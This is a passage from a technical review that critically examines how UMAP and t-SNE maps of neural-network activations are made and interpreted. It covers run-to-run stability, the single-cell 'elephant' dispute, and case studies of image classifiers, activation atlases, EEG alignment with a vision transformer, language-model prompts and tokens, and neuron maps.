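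An informative start might also put its own structure into the map. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, answer this objection for t-SNE by arguing that a random start is the greater source of artefacts, since the arrangement of the clusters then often depends strongly on the seed. They also found that an informative start led to solutions no worse than those from a random start, and that its broad arrangement survived the optimisation. This is a good argument against random starts, but errors in an informative starting layout can also survive the optimisation.

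### Repeated runs and subsamples

UMAP's random draws differ from run to run, even with the same starting layout. When umap-learn uses several processors, it also moves the points in an order that depends on how the computer schedules the work, as Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) explain in *ibUMAP*.

The stability test in *UMAP* varied the data as well as the random draws. McInnes and colleagues mapped random subsamples of a flow-cytometry dataset of one million cells, with 17 measurements each, and compared the cells' positions with those in a map of the full dataset. They measured the difference by normalised Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after shifting, scaling and rotating one map to fit the other as closely as possible. UMAP's error per cell with 5% of the cells was smaller than that of t-SNE or LargeVis (another relative of t-SNE) at any sample size.

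Part of this advantage probably comes from the starting layout, since UMAP used a spectral start and t-SNE normally starts at random. The dataset was also easy, because even 5% of it is 50,000 cells in only 17 dimensions. A researcher with 10,000 images and a layer of 512 neurons has fewer points and many more dimensions.

UMAP maps of the same data can keep a similar overall shape between runs but differ in their clusters. Chen and colleagues ran UMAP five times on the same protein measurements from 56,962 cells, with the same settings but no fixed seed, and then ran a clustering program, HDBSCAN, on each map. The distances between pairs of cells agreed well between runs, with a median rank correlation of 0.94. But a median of 21% of the cells changed cluster, and the number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45.

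The 21% includes many cells that hardly moved, because when a cluster splits in two, all the cells in one of the parts count as changed. But the range in the number of clusters means that comparing layers by counting clusters can mislead. On data like these, one map could show eight more clusters than another even when the underlying numbers are the same.

Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable. In tests by Chen and colleagues on 66 datasets, five runs of umap-learn with the same seed gave identical coordinates every time. A fixed seed also limits the program to a single processor, and on the protein data the run time rose from 15 to 49 seconds. Fixing the seed is useful for checking a colleague's figure, but it only selects one of the many maps UMAP could have drawn. Using the same seed for two layers doesn't cancel out the random variation, because the same random numbers act on two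 different neighbour graphs.

ibUMAP, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, replaces UMAP's randomly sampled pushes with a calculated field of repulsion. Repeated runs of ibUMAP agreed better than those of umap-learn about which points are neighbours on 58 of the 66 datasets. But the typical ibUMAP map was slightly less faithful to the original data, both in its neighbours and in its longer distances. On the protein data, the rank correlation between runs rose to 0.999, while 22% of the cells still changed cluster.

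Scores for a whole map can also miss a few points whose positions change from run to run. GhostUMAP2 (Jung, Fujiwara and Jo, 2026) looks for these points by testing how stable a point's position is under small changes to the starting layout and the random draws. This is useful when following a single image across layers. If the image sits between two clusters in one layer's map and inside one of them in the next, the change may come from an unstable position rather than a difference between the layers.

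Dennig and Keim (2026), in *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections*, also tested individual points, but on neural networks trained to imitate UMAP maps. They took one typical MNIST image from each class, made 2,000 noisy copies of each, and had a network place the copies on the map. With a small network, 29% of the copies landed closer to the typical image of another class. Training the network with a penalty for sensitivity to small changes reduced this to 0.6%. Trustworthiness, a standard score for how well a map preserves neighbours, was 0.86 in both cases. The error rates apply to these networks and not to ordinary UMAP, but they show that a standard quality score can miss a large difference in stability.

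### Clusters that change and noise that repeats

Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) carried out a much larger set of repeated runs for *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*. They ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets. Datasets with fewer than 100,000 points got 1,000 runs each, those with fewer than two million got 100, and the largest got 10. For every run, they calculated the Procrustes distance to the first run on the same dataset. Both the average distance and its spread differed greatly between datasets, so a stability figure from one dataset says little about another. (The choice of reference also matters, because an unusual first run would make all the others look unstable.)

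On an artificial dataset called circles-3D, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run. Two analysts using the same data and settings could therefore disagree about how many clusters there are.

The opposite problem arose with a cloud of points from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which is dense in the middle and thins out smoothly, with no clusters. UMAP drew patches of higher and lower density in it, and the patches were nearly the same every time. The median of 1,000 aligned maps was almost identical to a single map. Rerunning UMAP as a precaution would therefore have made an analyst more confident in structure that wasn't there.

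The patches repeat because all 1,000 runs used the same points, so the runs had nearly the same neighbour graph and starting layout and differed mainly in their random draws. Accidents of the sample, like the sparse spots in the cube, are part of the graph and appear in every run. Agreement between runs shows that UMAP draws one graph consistently, but only new or altered data can test whether that graph reflects anything beyond the sample.

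Nylund and colleagues propose a different remedy for each problem. For maps that change between runs, they align all the runs and take the median position of each point. Suppose a point lands on the left in 60% of runs and on the right in 40%. Its median position is on the left, while its mean would be in the middle, where it never landed. Because the median hides the other 40% of runs, Nylund and colleagues also colour each point by how far it moves. Median maps scored about as well as single runs on most quality measures. The exception was the neighbourhood hit, the average share of a point's nearest neighbours that belong to its own class.

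To reduce false structure that repeats across runs, they add random noise to the data or leave out some of the points before each run, and then take the median of the results. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patches and had little effect on the quality scores. Stronger noise and leaving out points both damaged local neighbourhoods but improved some measures of the broad arrangement.

A researcher could do something similar with activations by mapping each layer several times, each time from a different random half of the images. Structure that appears in every map is unlikely to be an accident of the sample. It can still come from UMAP itself, because if UMAP exaggerates the gaps between clusters, it will do so in every map.

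### The dispute over maps of single cells

Biologists routinely use UMAP and t-SNE to map single cells by the activity of their genes, but they disagree about whether these maps are useful. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data so much that the maps are counterproductive for exploration.

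Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the full data. The average Jaccard distance, which is the share of cells in the combined list that appear in only one of the two lists, was above 0.7. For two lists of 30, a distance above 0.7 means that fewer than 14 cells appear in both. Much of the loss happened before UMAP ran, because the usual procedure first reduces the data with PCA, and that step alone lost a similar share of neighbours. Skipping PCA didn't help and often reduced the overlap. The maps also rearranged the cell types. When Chari and Pachter ranked the types by their distance from one another, the rankings in the map and in the full data had a correlation of 0.4 or less.

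Chari and Pachter also argue from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma that preserving all distances between 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This overstates what the lemma implies for a given dataset, because the lemma has to cover the worst possible arrangement of points, while points on a flat sheet need only two dimensions. Their measurements on real cells are better evidence, and these do show severe distortion. For example, groups of cells that were all equally close together looked like other groups that were all equally far apart when plotted in the map.

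Another of their tests resembles a comparison of layers. They merged two datasets of pancreas cells with two methods, and in the full data both methods mixed the cells to a similar degree. In the UMAP maps, however, one result looked well mixed and the other looked unmixed. Making a separate map for each layer carries the same risk of showing a striking difference that is not in the data.

In the best-known part of the criticism, Chari and Pachter built a neural network called Picasso that forces data into any chosen outline, and used it to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant scored as well as or better than UMAP and t-SNE on their two measures of quality. They concluded that the standard maps are as arbitrary as the elephant.

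Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores on the same three datasets. They object that both measures concern only distances, and they added four others:

| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-class correlation | Whether the map keeps the distances between class centres | PCA best; elephant similar to UMAP and t-SNE or better |
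| Intra-class correlation | Whether the map keeps the spread of each class | PCA best; elephant similar to UMAP and t-SNE or better |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | How well a cell's neighbours in the map predict its class | UMAP and t-SNE above 90%; PCA and elephant below 62% |
| Nearest-neighbour recall | How many neighbours in the map are also neighbours in the full data | UMAP and t-SNE above 15%; PCA and elephant below 5% |
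| Silhouette score | How compact and separate the classes are | UMAP and t-SNE higher by more than 0.3 |
| Adjusted mutual information | How well clusters in the map match the classes | UMAP and t-SNE higher by more than 0.25 |

The class labels came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could favour methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells with known classes and reached the same conclusions. This result rebuts the elephant argument, because a map that separates the true classes is less arbitrary than one that mixes them.

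The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Recall was below 40% for every method, and a recall between 15% and 40% corresponds to a Jaccard distance between 0.92 and 0.75. The reply therefore confirms the criticism that the maps lose exact neighbours. But Lause and colleagues point out that the new neighbours are usually close in the full data and have the same cell type. They also agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should base further calculations on them.

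The two papers report different results on how well the maps keep class information. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's 50 nearest neighbours always predicted its label less accurately in the map than in higher-dimensional versions of the data. Lause and colleagues used 10 neighbours and mostly different datasets, and found that the map was at least as accurate as the full data. The number of neighbours may explain part of the difference, since the 50 nearest neighbours of a rare type of cell can include cells of other types.

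The silhouette scores are weaker evidence for the maps than the accuracy is. Lause and colleagues found much higher scores in the maps than in the full data, and they take this as a sign that distances in high dimensions reflect the classes poorly. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, which would also raise the silhouette scores.

The two groups still disagree about using the maps for exploration. Chari and Pachter want biologists to replace all-purpose maps with methods aimed at specific hypotheses. Lause and colleagues recommend the maps as a source of hypotheses, provided that researchers check each one in the full data. Their results support this for data that contain classes. They didn't test data without classes, and the Gaussian cloud example shows that UMAP can draw convincing structure in such data too.

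## Maps of inputs: case studies in which each point is an image or a token

The colours on an input map usually show a label, such as the class of each image. UMAP doesn't receive the labels, so well-separated colours are good evidence that a single layer's activations contain information about them. When the colours separate better in the next layer's map, researchers often conclude that the network has improved its sorting of the inputs, but this is harder to establish from maps alone.

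### Three small image classifiers

Meyes and colleagues compared layers in this way in 2020. They trained networks of the same design on three collections of small greyscale images, one network per collection: MNIST (handwritten digits), Kuzushiji-MNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). Each collection has ten classes. After 100 passes through 60,000 training images, the networks classified 99.0%, 95.3% and 91.2% of the test images correctly, respectively.

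They mapped the 9,984 test images once for each layer, without averaging over positions in the image, so the first convolutional layer's map used 12,544 numbers per image and the output layer's map used ten. They briefly tried other neighbour counts and minimum distances, saw no clear improvement in the maps, and kept the umap-learn defaults (15 and 0.1, with Euclidean distance). They started all the maps from the same layout and used Procrustes alignment to fit each one to the previous layer's map.

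To measure how well the classes separated, they computed the neighbourhood hit of each map, with $n$ for the number of images and $k$ for the number of nearest neighbours counted:

$$\text{NH} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{neighbours of } i \text{ in the same class as } i}{k}$$

If five of a point's six neighbours share its class, the point scores 83%. A random arrangement of ten equally large classes would score about 10%. Meyes and colleagues set $k$ to 6 because the results then agreed with their visual impression of the maps, so the score isn't an independent check on that impression.

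In the Kuzushiji-MNIST network, the neighbourhood hit rose with depth. The second convolutional layer already scored higher than the raw images, and Meyes and colleagues inferred that a network needs at least two convolutional layers to extract useful features. The clusters became denser and more distinct up to the first fully connected layer. After that, some clusters, such as those for classes 3 and 9, moved closer together.

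The inference about two layers is weak. The map of the raw images also served as the starting layout and used a minimum distance of 0.8, while the maps of the layers used 0.1, so the maps differ in settings as well as data. Testing whether a network needs two convolutional layers would also require training a network with only one.

Two classes, 5 and 8, stayed split into separate clusters even in the output layer. Meyes and colleagues took this as a sign that the output layer can represent more than the ten labelled classes. Images of the same class in this collection can look very different, so a split in the early layers is unsurprising. The split in the output layer needs another explanation, which may be that the layer's ten numbers are log-probabilities. A wrong class with a log-probability of −10 has a probability of about 0.00005, and one with −20 has about 0.000000002. Both are practically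 zero, but the log-probabilities are 10 units apart in Euclidean distance. Two groups of images that the network classifies with equal confidence can therefore lie far apart. The split could also come from the starting layout, if the groups began in different places and had few links between them.

### What the neighbourhood hit measures

Meyes and colleagues computed the score on the two-dimensional map, so it reflects both the separation in the activations and any that UMAP adds or removes. Suppose an image is linked to 14 neighbours in the activations, eight (57%) from its own class and six from another. On the map, the image can't sit in both clusters, and eight links usually pull harder than six, so it will usually land in its own class's cluster. There, its six nearest neighbours may all belong to its class, which gives a score of 100%. With six links to its own class and eight to the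 other, it would probably land in the wrong cluster and score close to 0%. A change of two neighbours out of 14 between layers can therefore produce a much larger change in the score.

The flat map can also lower the score by making classes that are separate in the activations overlap. Since Meyes and colleagues used the same images, settings and starting layout for every layer, some of these distortions may be similar in all the maps. One would also expect a steady rise over several layers in a network trained to classify. The rise is therefore believable, but the size of each step could come largely from UMAP.

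Meyes and colleagues don't report a comparison with untrained networks, but *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2016) does. It uses the same score, also with six neighbours, on maps made with t-SNE at its default settings. Besides MNIST, it uses SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). All maps for a given collection show the same 2,000 randomly chosen test images. The paper maps only fully connected layers, so there were no image positions to average over.

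| Images | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw images | 89.12% |
| MNIST | Last hidden layer, before training | 83.78% |
| MNIST | Last hidden layer, after training | 98.36% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, before training | 20.94% |
| SVHN | First hidden layer, after training | 52.78% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, after training | 67.00% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer of a convolutional network, after training | 85.02% |
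| CIFAR-10 | Last hidden layer of a convolutional network, after training | 53.43% |

An untrained network scored almost 84% on MNIST. Digits of the same class already look alike, and random weights preserve much of this similarity, so a network can score high without having learned anything. The gain from training is more informative than the score itself, and it was about 15 percentage points on MNIST and 46 on SVHN. On SVHN, the score also rose from the first to the last hidden layer. This comparison is cleaner than those of Meyes and colleagues because both layers have 1,000 neurons.

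A low neighbourhood hit is harder to interpret than a high one. On CIFAR-10 it was 53%, but the network classified about 79% of the same images correctly, so the last hidden layer must contain more information about the classes than the map shows. Rauber and colleagues likewise conclude that although clear separation on a map implies an easy classification task, poor separation doesn't imply a difficult one.

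Their best example of a discovery from a map concerns SVHN, where each class formed two clusters. When they looked at the images, they found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They guessed that this difference made the task harder, so they converted the images to outlines, which look the same in both cases, and retrained the networks. The double clusters disappeared. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points in the fully connected network and by 0.65 in the convolutional one. The map supplied the hypothesis, and the evidence for it came from the images and the retraining. (Outlines also remove other variation, so the rise in accuracy may not be due to the backgrounds alone.)

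### Removing half of a layer

Meyes and colleagues also disabled random units in their networks by setting their weights and biases to zero, counting each convolutional filter as one unit. Disabling a small share of a layer had little effect on accuracy, so they focused on disabling half of a layer and averaged the changes over 100 random selections. Classes that were harder for the intact network tended to lose more accuracy, but with only ten classes the correlations (0.60 for Kuzushiji-MNIST, 0.48 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.26 for MNIST) were not statistically significant.

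In the Kuzushiji-MNIST network, removing half of the first convolutional layer cut accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for class 1 but by only 0.4 for class 2. The neighbourhood hit hardly changed in any layer before the output layer. In the output layer's map, the misclassified images, most of them from class 1, no longer formed separate clusters. Meyes and colleagues concluded that the damage distorted the representation of class 1 and that the distortion grew from layer to layer.

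The maps don't establish this growth, because damage in a single class has little effect on the average score. Each class has about 1,000 test images, so a drop of 30.9 points means about 310 more errors, or 3% of all the images. The neighbourhood hit would fall by about 6 points if these images scattered among the other classes, but it might not fall at all if they moved together.

The damage may also have been large before the output layer without changing the maps. Suppose it shifted the last hidden layer's activations for all images of class 1 by the same amount in the same direction. The distances between those activations would stay the same, and so would their neighbours, as long as they didn't come close to another class. UMAP would draw almost the same map, because the map depends on where activations lie relative to one another. But the output layer's weights are fixed, so the shift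 would change the totals they produce and could lower accuracy by giving another class the highest total.

In the intact network, the images of class 2 came together in a single cluster. After the damage they stayed in several clusters, yet accuracy for the class barely changed, so a network can evidently give the same label to separate clusters. Separation in the raw images was also a poor guide to the effects of damage. In the MNIST network, the map of the raw images separated classes 7 and 3 equally well, but accuracy changed most for class 7 and least for class 3.

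### The activation atlas

Coloured points show how a layer groups its inputs, but not which visual features the groups share. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) replaced the points with pictures. They ran one million training images through InceptionV1, the image classifier that won the main ImageNet competition in 2014. From each image they took a layer's activations at one random position away from the edges, so each point in an atlas represents one patch of an image, with no pooling over positions. They do not give UMAP's neighbour count, minimum distance or distance measure in the article.

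Carter and colleagues divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an image that would produce roughly that average in the network. An atlas of a middle layer has regions of animal heads, plants, water, buildings and text. An earlier layer has a vague "mammalian" area, and the next layer separates animals from people. Sand and water have separate cells in a middle layer, while a late layer has cells that show both. They interpret this as the fusion of two concepts.

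Averaging could produce the same picture without any fusion. Suppose half of the activations in a cell are (1, 0), for sand alone, and the other half are (0, 1), for water alone. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and an image generated from it would show both, although no activation combines them. This can happen whenever UMAP puts different activations in the same cell. Fusion is plausible in a late layer, where each position responds to a larger part of the image, but one would have to examine the individual activations to confirm it.

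Carter and colleagues tested some of the features they found. When they compared the features that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark", one of the shark features resembled the red stitching of a baseball. They pasted a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, and the network changed its answer to great white shark. In a larger test with ten such patches on 1,000 images per class, the network's answer changed to the intended class for about two in five images. These results are good evidence that the features affect the network's answers, but they don't validate the positions on the UMAP map, because Carter and colleagues found these features by ranking how strongly each one supports either class.

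The article also says that similar features appear in random places in the atlases of different layers, and that the choice of grid size can hide important features. The aligned maps of Meyes and colleagues are therefore more suitable than an atlas for comparing layers.

### A vision transformer and brain recordings

The older studies by Rauber, Carter and Meyes used small networks. None of these was a transformer, the design used in current language models and many vision models. Recent studies apply the same kind of map to models with billions of parameters.

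Du, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, wanted to use EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to identify which picture a person was looking at. They compared the recordings with different layers of InternViT, a vision transformer with 5.5 billion parameters. Each of their maps has 400 points: 200 test images and one volunteer's average EEG response to each.

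The points are projected vectors, not raw activations. For the middle layers, Du and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions in the image. They then trained two projections, one for the EEG and one for the images, to bring each response close to its own image. They fitted a single UMAP per layer to the projected vectors, but don't state the distance measure or the settings.

In the maps of the early layers, the EEG responses and the images formed two separate clusters. They mixed in the middle layers, most strongly between layers 20 and 32, and separated again towards the final output. Identification accuracy followed a similar pattern. Averaged over ten volunteers, the method picked the right image out of 200 in 82.6% of cases at layer 28 and 55.9% at the final output. The maps and the accuracy figures both come from the projected vectors, so the maps are not independent geometric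 evidence that the middle layers match the EEG best, although Du and colleagues describe them that way.

The method can still identify the right image when the map separates EEG vectors from image vectors. For the volunteer in the maps, it did so in 52.5% of cases at the final output, against 0.5% by chance. A constant offset between the two kinds of vectors may explain this. If all the EEG vectors are shifted at right angles to the directions in which the images differ, each one can still be closer to its own image than to any other image. But its nearest neighbours will be other EEG vectors, so UMAP will draw two clusters.

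The last map also differs from the others in pooling. Instead of averaging over positions, Du and colleagues used a single summary vector that the transformer computes for the final output. In their own tests at one early layer, replacing the plain average with weights learned for each image raised the accuracy from 47.4% to 78.1%. Averaging may therefore partly explain the poor match in the early layers.

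The maps have fewer than 500 points, the level below which McInnes and colleagues advise caution. On their own, they show that one volunteer's EEG and image vectors share more neighbours in the middle layers than at either end. The accuracy figures for ten volunteers and eight vision models are much stronger evidence that middle layers work best for this task.

### Prompts in language models

For language models, a point is often a whole prompt. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) maps short medical sentences layer by layer in five open models, including Llama3.3-70B and Gemma3-27B. The sentences follow templates such as "He is 20 years old", with ages from 1 to 100, or "A patient takes Atorvastatin". The maps use cosine distance, a neighbour count of 15 and a minimum distance of 0.1. Marinescu and colleagues don't say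 whether the activations come from the last token of a sentence or from an average over its tokens, which makes the maps hard to reproduce.

In Llama3.3-70B, the ages formed a curve, and at layer 37 the curve broke between 17 and 18. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the model separates teenagers from adults. They support this with a linear regression that predicts age, but its inputs are the positions on the map, so it would reproduce any break that UMAP introduced. The location of the break is better evidence, because it fell at the same age for "he", "she" and "someone", and a break introduced by UMAP would be unlikely to fall exactly at the legal age of adulthood. Measuring the distances between successive ages in the activations would show whether the break exists there or only on the map.

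They also computed silhouette scores in a 30-dimensional UMAP embedding. Thirty dimensions can preserve more of the data's structure than two, but the distances are still measured in the embedding rather than between the original activations. In Llama3.3-70B, drugs grouped better by medical specialty (0.19 ± 0.13 at the best layer) than by mechanism of action (0.07 ± 0.08), though both scores are low and their ranges overlap. Specialty also scored higher than mechanism in all six medical models they added, but most of these are Llama variants, so the six results aren't independent.

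Conclusions about layers also depend on whether one looks at where the scores rise fastest or where they peak. Marinescu and colleagues mark the layers where the silhouette score rises fastest, and use this along with three other methods to place most of the medical knowledge of Llama3.3-70B in the first half of its 80 layers. But the scores peak much later, at layer 63 for symptoms and layer 78 for drugs by specialty.

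The most doubtful claim by Marinescu and colleagues concerns Gemma3-27B, whose activations appear to collapse into a few tight blobs at layer 20 and recover later. UMAP rescales every layer, so a map can't show whether the activations have come closer together. They still suggest that Google add a penalty during training to prevent the collapse. They also propose fine-tuning models with a penalty computed from where the ages fall on a UMAP map, which could train a model to correct a flaw that exists only in the map.

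Other recent studies of prompts raise similar problems. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) maps statements from personality questionnaires and reports that the silhouette score on the two-dimensional map tends to fall in deeper layers, while the distances within each group grow. The rise in distances is weak evidence about the activations, again because UMAP sets the scale of each map. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) maps emotional content in three models, using for each layer the neighbour count between 3 and 12 that best preserves neighbours. This gives each layer a good map, but the maps of two layers may then differ because one links each point to 3 neighbours and the other to 12. The paper also applies classical multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve distances, and finds similar groups of positive, neutral and negative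 emotions. This agreement makes the groups more credible than UMAP alone would.

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) also uses several methods, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, to map a model's activations for the same texts in different languages. With all three, the points cluster by language in the early and late layers, and the languages mix in the middle layers. PCA doesn't pull neighbours together, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of UMAP. The paper infers that the middle layers encode meaning independently of language, but the mixing alone doesn't show this, because the languages could mix without translations of the same sentence lying near each other.

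### Single tokens

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, mapped individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. They used two models, GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, and text from books published before 1919. They call the first model GPT-2 Large but describe 12 transformer blocks, the number in the smallest GPT-2. Each block has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running vector for each token. Ning and colleagues recorded the outputs before this addition.

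In one case study, each point is the output of one component for one token, with no pooling. The middle layers of a model share one map instead of each having its own. UMAP was fitted to 100,000 random points with cosine distance, and 500,000 other points were then placed on the finished map. For LLaMa-7B, PCA first reduced the activations from 4,096 dimensions to 512. The remaining settings were chosen by trial and error.

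The attention outputs and the MLP outputs occupied different regions in every repeated run. They also separated in PCA projections, although Ning and colleagues had averaged the points in those projections over many texts, which makes any separation clearer. Because the separation held across repeated runs and a second method, it is one of the better-supported findings from a map of activations. But it concerns the components of a model, not how the model sorts its inputs.

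Their stability tests also uncovered a serious error. In some maps of LLaMa-7B, a few outliers lay so far from the rest that they squeezed almost all the other points into a small area. Ning and colleagues traced some of these outliers to their texts. One was the full stop after "Russian Pancakes" in a recipe, and 134 others were vertical bars in another text. The full stop and the bars almost coincided on the map, but the full stop's activation vector was nearly at right angles to that of one of the bars, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The bars had similarities of about 0.9 to one another.

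This may happen because UMAP places each new point near its closest neighbours among the fitted points, however distant they are. If the fitted sample contains only a few unusual points, very different outliers can end up beside the same few points. Ning and colleagues spent a full day adjusting the settings but could not remove the problem. A larger sample made it worse. Fitting on 100,000 points often gave a map without outliers, while fitting on 500,000 nearly always produced extreme ones.

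## Maps of neurons: case studies in which each point is a unit or a learned feature

On a neuron map, two neurons should lie close together when they respond similarly across the inputs. Since every layer receives the same set of inputs, a single run of UMAP can place neurons from several layers on one map, which avoids the differences caused by fitting each layer separately. But researchers first have to choose how to measure the similarity between two neurons' responses, and that choice can greatly change the map.

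### Choosing a distance between neurons

Take three neurons and their responses to the same four images:

$$u = (0, 1, 0, 1), \quad v = (0, 10, 0, 10), \quad w = (1, 0, 1, 0)$$

Neuron $v$ responds to the same images as $u$, ten times as strongly. Neuron $w$ responds only to the other two images.

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ | 12.7 | 0 | 0 |
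| $u$ and $w$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Euclidean distance, the default in umap-learn, places $u$ six times closer to the neuron with the opposite behaviour than to $v$, which has the same behaviour. Cosine and correlation distance both place $u$ close to $v$.

Correlation distance is cosine distance after subtracting each neuron's average response. This matters because a neuron's bias can add a constant to its activation. If two neurons differ by 0.1 on each of 9,984 images and are otherwise identical, their Euclidean distance is $0.1 \times \sqrt{9984}$, or about 10, while their correlation distance is 0. Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, report that biases are in practice the main source of variation between neurons. They also argue that the absolute size of an activation means little, since the next layer can magnify it with a larger weight.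 They therefore z-score each neuron, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. For $p$ inputs, the squared Euclidean distance between two z-scored neurons is

$$\|z_i - z_j\|^2 = 2p\,(1 - r_{ij})$$

where $r_{ij}$ is their correlation. Z-scoring followed by Euclidean distance thus gives the same nearest neighbours as correlation distance.

Both choices have drawbacks. A neuron whose activation varies between 0 and 0.001 counts as much as one that varies between 0 and 10, even if the small variation has no effect on the network. Correlation distance also puts $u$ and $w$ as far apart as possible, although each response exactly determines the other. To group such opposites, a researcher could use $1 - |r|$ instead.

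Neurons that never fire need separate treatment. With a ReLU, a neuron whose pre-activation is negative for every input has a column of zeros. All such neurons coincide under Euclidean distance, and they lie close to any neuron that responds weakly. If there are more of them than the neighbour count, they link only to one another and can form a cluster that reflects no shared function. Cosine distance, correlation distance and z-scores all require dividing by zero for these neurons, so the software has to fill in an arbitrary value. It is safer to remove them and report how many there were.

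Whether a neuron fires depends on the inputs. In a dataset that contains only dogs, a car detector and a teapot detector may both stay inactive and look identical. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One of CLIP's units responds to Star Wars, but ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has no Star Wars images. The unit's strongest responses there therefore suggest a different concept, and a map based on ImageNet would place the unit according to those responses. The proportion of each kind of image also affects the map. If nine in ten images show dogs, the distances between neurons mostly reflect how they respond to dogs.

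### Four colourings of one map

Meyes and colleagues drew a neuron map for each of their three image classifiers, again with Euclidean distance. They coloured the neurons by layer and by three other quantities to look for "functional neuron populations", groups of neurons that work together.

One of these quantities was the neuron's activation in response to a single example image. Another was its selectivity for a class,

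$$AS = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{else}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{else}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{else}}$ is its average across the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for trousers and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The remaining quantity has the same form but uses $\Delta$, the change in the network's accuracy after removing the neuron:

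$$AES = \frac{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\text{else}}}{\Delta_{\max} + \Delta_{\text{else}}}$$

In the Fashion-MNIST network, different groups of neurons were active for different classes. The neurons most selective for a class formed different clusters from those most active for it. More than twice as many neurons were most selective for trousers as for pullovers (class 2), and almost three times as many affected accuracy most selectively for trousers. Because the colourings did not match, Meyes and colleagues concluded that no single measure describes a neuron's role.

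The conclusion is reasonable, but some of the mismatch follows from the definitions. A neuron that averages 0.03 for trousers and 0.01 for everything else also has a selectivity of 0.5, because the formula cancels out the size of the activations. The activation colouring depends on size, and it uses one image where selectivity uses a whole class, so the two colourings would differ even in a network with a simple division of labour. A selectivity of 0 is also ambiguous, because neurons that respond equally to every class have it, and Meyes and colleagues assign the same value to neurons that never fire.

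The ablation measure is less reliable than the selectivity. Changes in accuracy can be negative, unlike average activations after a ReLU, so the denominator can come close to zero. If removing a neuron raises accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for one class and lowers it by an average of 0.2 for the others, the formula gives 5. If it lowers the others by 0.29, the formula gives 59. With about 1,000 test images per class, 0.3 points is three images. Meyes and colleagues then divided by the largest value to set the colours, so one extreme neuron could make the rest look unimportant.

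The neuron counts also depend on the architecture. Each filter in the first convolutional layer has 196 points on the map, one for each position in its 14-by-14 output after pooling, and removing the filter gives them all the same ablation value. (The paper gives 25 points per filter, which is the number of weights in a 5-by-5 filter.) A difference of ten filters between two classes would appear as a difference of 1,960 neurons.

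Meyes and colleagues also tested whether classes with more dedicated neurons are easier to separate. For each network they correlated the number of neurons per class with the class's neighbourhood hit on a UMAP map of the test images:

| Network | Neurons most selective for the class | Neurons with the most selective ablation effect on the class |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | $r = 0.61$, $p = 0.06$ | $r = 0.68$, $p = 0.03$ |
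| MNIST | $r = 0.28$, $p = 0.44$ | $r = -0.31$, $p = 0.38$ |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | $r = 0.30$, $p = 0.40$ | $r = 0.50$, $p = 0.14$ |

Each correlation uses ten classes. If there were no relationship, six independent tests would still produce at least one $p$-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time, so the single significant result is weak evidence.

### Do neurons group by layer?

On a map coloured by layer, a patch of one colour may show only that the neurons' activations are of similar size, not that the neurons have a common function. Meyes and colleagues scaled the activation colours separately for each layer because the values differed so much between layers, but they don't report doing the same for the map itself. Two neurons in different layers that respond to the same images could therefore end up far apart, like $u$ and $v$.

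The first layer's large share of the points adds to the problem. Neighbouring positions of a first-layer filter cover overlapping patches of the image, so their responses tend to be similar. With a neighbour count of 15, all of a first-layer neuron's neighbours can easily be copies of its own filter, however neurons in other layers respond. Mapping whole filters instead of grid positions, and using correlation distance, would remove much of both effects.

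Some evidence suggests that layers mix when differences in activation size are removed. Gigante and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 64 neurons on MNIST and mapped its z-scored activations. Neurons from different layers often lay close together. Their network and mapping method differed from those of Meyes and colleagues, so this doesn't prove that layers would also mix in the Meyes maps, but it does make activation size a serious alternative to function as the explanation for any separation there.

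### Following neurons through training

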